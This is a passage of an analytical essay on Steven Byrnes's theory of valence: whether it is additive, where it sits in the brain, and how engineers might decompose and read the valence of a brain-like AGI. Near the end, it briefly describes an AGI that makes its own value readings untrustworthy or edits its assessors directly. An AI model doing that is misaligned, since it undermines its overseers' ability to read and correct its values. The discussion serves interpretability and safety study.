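Byrnes describes valence both as additive and as "some kind of weighted average", but sums and averages can rank options differently, as the less-is-more effect in monkeys illustrates. He has discussed a similar hypothetical choice among five lovely plates, the same five plates with ten ugly ones, and five OK plates. He suspects that some people would prefer the fifteen plates to the five lovely ones because they get more plates, but prefer the five OK plates to the fifteen because the average quality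 is higher. They would also prefer the lovely plates to the OK ones, so their preferences would be circular. His explanation is that some comparisons draw attention to the number of plates and others to their quality. This is plausible, but if attention can produce either result, the explanation predicts very little unless someone measures attention separately.

Thoughts about opposing something are the most obvious counterexamples to the idea that a thought's valence is a simple sum of the valences of its concepts. Byrnes gives the example of a pro-Israel reader who dislikes Hamas and thinks "I will fight against Hamas." If valence were a simple sum, disliking Hamas more would make this thought less appealing, but it makes the thought more appealing. Byrnes answers that "Hamas as the subject of my righteous indignation" is a separate concept with its own positive valence.

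A reader objected in the comments that Byrnes was constructing new concepts after the fact to fit a linear model, and had given little reason to expect that suitable ones would always exist. The reader asked how a person comes to have a privileged set of concepts that explains her valences. Byrnes replied that he hadn't tried to justify the claim and that the rest of the series hardly relied on it. He expected the weaker claim that valence is approximately linear under some circumstances to be enough. He also declined to discuss how the cortex represents concepts, because he would prefer researchers to work that out later rather than sooner.

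The objection is strong, and the reply concedes most of it. Byrnes gave a better answer when he rewrote part of the post in June 2026. He now applies the claim only to the learned guess, which he says is roughly linear for neuroanatomical and algorithmic reasons that he doesn't spell out in the post. The actual valence can differ from the guess when an innate drive overrides it, and he thinks this explains why people enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat. He suggests that people who think "I'm gonna avoid traffic" mostly imagine clear roads, which are simply good, but he isn't sure of the details.

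Byrnes suspects that the brain can also blend the guess with the signal from the drives. One way to write this is

actual valence = (1 − *k*) × guess + *k* × drive signal,

where *k* is 0 when the brain relies entirely on the guess and 1 when a drive overrides it completely. Suppose a woman's guess for eating chocolate is 0.8, but she feels sick and her innate circuits give the thought −1. If *k* is 0.5, the actual valence is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and she drops the thought even though each concept contributes as much to the guess as before.

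This version of the claim is more precise about where departures from a sum should come from. It is also hard to test from behaviour, because behaviour depends on the actual valence, and any departure could be attributed to an innate drive. A proper test would have to measure the valence guess directly.

### Where valence would be in the brain

In Byrnes's account, the cortex produces thoughts, the striatum makes a learned guess at their valence, and circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, not the vmPFC, set the actual valence. An essay in Asterisk describes the guess as the output of one *Thought Assessor* among perhaps hundreds or thousands. These circuits learn to predict innate signals, such as whether a thought will lead to crying or goosebumps, and Byrnes expects to find most of them in the extended striatum. The essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

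The imaging evidence doesn't rule out these locations. In the largest meta-analysis of value signals, the ventral striatum met the same criteria as the vmPFC, and neither result shows which region computes the total.

As part of the cortex, the vmPFC would have to help produce the thoughts whose valence other regions assess. This could explain why people with vmPFC damage still make decisions readily but have trouble with objects whose value depends on a combination of parts. They may struggle to form the thought of the combination, while the regions that assess thoughts still work. Byrnes doesn't make this argument in his posts on valence, and the lesion studies weren't designed to test it.

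The vmPFC could still track total value without computing it. Byrnes proposes that the part of the brain that produces thoughts receives a copy of the valence signal, much as it receives sights and sounds, and uses it to learn how situations feel. In a scanner, a region that received this copy would look like a value region, and so would a region that helped to compute valence.

### Matching attributes to concepts

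The table compares the food experiments with Byrnes's account. He supplies the entries in the second column, but the matches themselves are mostly inferences.

| Food experiments | Byrnes's account | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute, such as taste | Concept in a thought | Inference, since both contribute to a total |
| Subjective value of a food | Valence of the thought of eating it | Inference, since both are meant to predict what a person does |
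| Weights that shift with cues and gaze | Weights that depend on what the thought attends to | Byrnes links the weights to attention, but the link to food cues is an inference |
| Value signal in the vmPFC | Possibly a copy of the valence signal | Inference, and the weakest, because Byrnes places valence elsewhere |
| Hunger | Innate drive | Byrnes counts hunger as a drive, but the experiments rarely varied it |

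The first match is only approximate. A taste rating can be high or low, whereas a concept is more like something present in a thought to some degree. In the weighted-sum model, health contributes its rating multiplied by its weight. In Byrnes's account, "unhealthy" could be a concept with its own negative valence, and attention would determine how much it counts. The two accounts can give the same total, but "weight" means slightly different things in them.

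The evidence on self-control fits Byrnes's account fairly well. He describes a smoker who wants to quit. If she thinks mainly about the sensations of smoking, the thought has positive valence and she lights a cigarette. If she thinks of herself as someone trying to quit, the thought has negative valence and she doesn't. Shifting her attention is enough, so she needs no separate controller to block the action. Changed weights also explain the food experiments better than a controller that leaves value intact, although the experiments don't show that attention always causes the change.

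### One thought at one moment

In the earlier examples, the chocolate (+2 for taste, −2 for health) had a value of 0.8, with 1.2 from taste and −0.4 from health. Suppose a cue to consider health raises the health weight to 0.5.

| | From taste | From health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Health weight rises to 0.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Taste weight also falls to 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

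In every row, the woman has the same two concepts in mind and the same opinion of the chocolate's taste and healthiness. She keeps the thought of eating it in the first two rows and drops that thought in the third. The third row is the most realistic for someone who has seen a health cue, because such cues usually make taste less influential as well as making health more influential.

A decomposition therefore describes one thought at one moment. An engineer who recorded the first row and concluded that an AGI valued chocolate at 0.8 would be wrong as soon as something drew its attention to health. To predict what the AGI would do, the engineer would also need to know which thoughts it was likely to have and what would direct its attention within them.

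A list of every concept and its valence also wouldn't be a list of wants. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes argues that the valence of a broad concept, such as religion or capitalism, is a learned rule of thumb that makes plans involving the concept seem somewhat better or worse, rather than a judgement about anything in particular. Someone with warm feelings about "capitalism" might still oppose most of the policies that other people call capitalist.

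The valences of the concepts also change as a person thinks. If someone keeps switching between her resolution to go to the gym and how cold it is there, Byrnes expects each idea to take on some of the other's valence, so that the resolution becomes a little less motivating and the cold a little less off-putting. If an AGI learned this way, thinking about a plan several times would change how the plan's valence was divided among its concepts.

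### Concepts that nobody chose

In the food experiments, researchers decided in advance to ask about taste and health. An AGI would learn its own concepts, and an engineer would first have to find out what they were. The engineer couldn't work them out from the valence function alone, because the same total can be split in more than one way.

Suppose an AGI uses the woman's original weights, but thinks in terms of "overall quality", which is the average of taste and health, and "indulgence", which is half of taste minus health. The weighted sum becomes

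*V* = 0.8 × quality + 0.4 × indulgence.

The chocolate has a quality of 0 and an indulgence of 2, so it is worth 0.8. The apple, rated +1 for taste and +2 for health, has a quality of 1.5 and an indulgence of −0.5, so it is worth 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. These are the same values as before, and the two versions give the same value for every possible food. But the chocolate is attractive in the first version because its taste outweighs its unhealthiness, and in the second purely because it is indulgent.

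The reader who asked about a privileged set of concepts pointed out the same gap. To choose between the versions, an engineer would need evidence about how the AGI represents foods, such as whether it learns or forgets indulgence as a unit. This evidence may be hard to get from single neurons. Byrnes expects a thought such as "I will go to the café" to be a pattern across practically the whole cortex, whose neurons also take part in other thoughts.

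Learning can also divide credit between concepts in ways that nobody intended. Byrnes suggests that the first concept to predict a reward well tends to keep the credit, because no prediction error remains to drive learning about the others. Suppose that two AGIs encounter sweet foods only in brown wrappers, and that each food is worth 1.2. One learns about sweetness first, so it assigns 1.2 to sweetness and 0 to the wrapper. The other learns about both together at the same rate, so it assigns 0.6 to each. They would assign the same value to every food they had encountered, but the first would value a sweet food in a white wrapper at 1.2 and the second at 0.6.

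Correlated attributes cause the same problem in human experiments. But an engineer who could read the AGI's learned weights would at least know how it had divided credit among those attributes, and could predict its mistake before it encountered a white wrapper.

### Splitting valence by drive

Designers could also split valence by the innate drives behind it. Byrnes proposes giving a brain-like AGI a separate learned predictor for each drive. The drives might include curiosity, altruism and following norms. A fixed, human-readable formula, such as a weighted average, would combine the predictions. The designers would choose the drives, much as experimenters choose attributes, so they wouldn't have to discover the AGI's concepts first.

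The two ways of splitting valence are compatible. Suppose the woman's 0.8 for chocolate comes from two drives, one to eat and one to be admired.

| | Drive to eat | Drive to be admired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1.3 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Unhealthiness | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |

The rows show each concept's contribution, and the columns show each drive's. Byrnes's predictors would output the column totals. They could do this even for a plan that nobody understood or that served a drive only through many intermediate steps. Designers could also change the weight on a drive at any time. If they halved the weight on being admired, the valence of the chocolate would immediately rise to 1.3 − 0.25 = 1.05.

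The column totals don't show what the plan is. An AGI's plan might score highly on a curiosity drive because the AGI wants to read a book or because it wants to see what would happen if the power grid failed. Byrnes calls the method "ersatz interpretability" because it can be used to answer only a fixed set of questions about a thought.

Byrnes has also imagined recording how each concept got its valence. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out to check Twitter. Later he began taking it out without knowing why, because reaching for it had gained a valence of its own. A record linking the phone to Twitter, and Twitter to an innate drive, would explain the habit in a way its current valence can't. He presents this as brainstorming and doesn't know whether it would work.

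### What an AGI knows and what moves it

Researchers can decode information from a brain region even when the brain doesn't use that information for the choice, and an AGI's concepts would raise the same problem. Byrnes, for example, has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is more or less indifferent to the thought of taking it. He explains that the brain's valence guesses change a great deal after first-hand experience of something and hardly at all after reading about it.

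A decoder applied to an AGI in a similar position might clearly detect the concept "intensely pleasurable" whenever the AGI thought about some action, even if the concept contributed nothing to the valence. An engineer could easily infer from the decoder's output that the AGI was tempted.

Decoding valence itself could also go wrong. Byrnes distinguishes real valence, which determines whether a thought stays, from imagined valence, which is part of the thought's content. Someone who says she would be furious if a friend lied to her is imagining fury, but her heart may be beating only slightly faster than usual. Similarly, an AGI could predict that it would enjoy some future situation without being motivated to bring it about. A decoder trained on how good the AGI expected situations to be might pick up imagined valence instead of real valence. The engineer could test for this by changing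 the decoded signal and seeing whether the AGI dropped the thought.

### Combinations and the number of concepts

Byrnes's account can handle the gloves that are worth 1 only as a pair, provided the AGI has a concept for the pair. That concept would serve the same function as the interaction term.

But this makes the claim of linearity easy to satisfy. Ten concepts that are each either present or absent can form 1,023 combinations. If every combination could count as a concept with its own valence, a sum could reproduce any set of valences. The claim has content only if there are far fewer concepts than possible combinations and someone identifies the concepts before looking at the valences.

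An engineer could do this with a brain-like AGI by identifying the concepts from how the AGI recognises and predicts things, estimating their valences from one set of thoughts, and then predicting the learned guess for new combinations of those concepts. If the predictions failed for gloves but worked for most other things, the guess would be approximately linear, as in Byrnes's weaker version. Byrnes would not expect the actual valence to pass the same test whenever an innate drive was active.

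### Recording and changing every unit

Unlike researchers who study people, an engineer could record every unit of an AGI running on a computer and change any of them while leaving the rest alone.

In the simplest experiment, she would switch off one concept at a time and record the change in the learned guess.

| Switched off | Chocolate: guess falls by | Gloves: guess falls by |
|---|---|---|
| First part (taste or left glove) | 1.2 | 1 |
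| Second part (health or right glove) | −0.4 | 1 |
| Both parts | 0.8 | 1 |

For the chocolate, the first two rows add up to the third, so the guess is additive. For the gloves, the first two rows add up to 2, but switching off both lowers the guess by only 1. Brain scans can't provide this test, because nobody can remove the idea of healthiness from a person's thought of chocolate.

The experiment would still need care. Byrnes notes that the parts of a thought constrain one another, so removing one may leave a combination that the AGI would never think of by itself. The valence of that combination might reveal little about the AGI's normal motives. Byrnes also believes that the brain tries to replace the bad parts of a thought and keep the good ones. An AGI that did the same might replace the missing concept with another, so the engineer would have to measure the valence guess before that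 happened.

The critic is a natural place to start. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the *critic* estimates how good a situation or plan is, and the *actor* chooses what to do. *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests that a system's values may be much easier to read and edit in a separate critic than in the rest of the network. An engineer could inspect the connections into the critic to see which ones it relied on, which would avoid much of the doubt about whether a decodable signal is used. She would still have to work out what the signals on those connections meant.

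A capable AGI might also make its own readings less trustworthy, which volunteers in a scanner have little reason to do. Byrnes points out that the part of the brain that produces thoughts is always searching for ones with high valence, so it will also tend to find thoughts that the assessors overrate. An AGI might even be able to edit its assessors directly. He thinks that asking whether people could trust the readings from a very powerful AGI is essentially the same as asking whether its learned values match the ones its designers intended.

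His more recent writing is also cautious about relying on interpretability alone. According to an automatically generated summary on the EA Forum, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved obstacles. Continual learning is a particular problem for any decomposition of valence. A person's taste and health ratings can become out of date within hours after a large meal, and an AGI that never stopped learning could acquire new concepts as well as new weights. An engineer would have to keep measuring both as long as the system ran, and developers racing competitors might not wait for the results.
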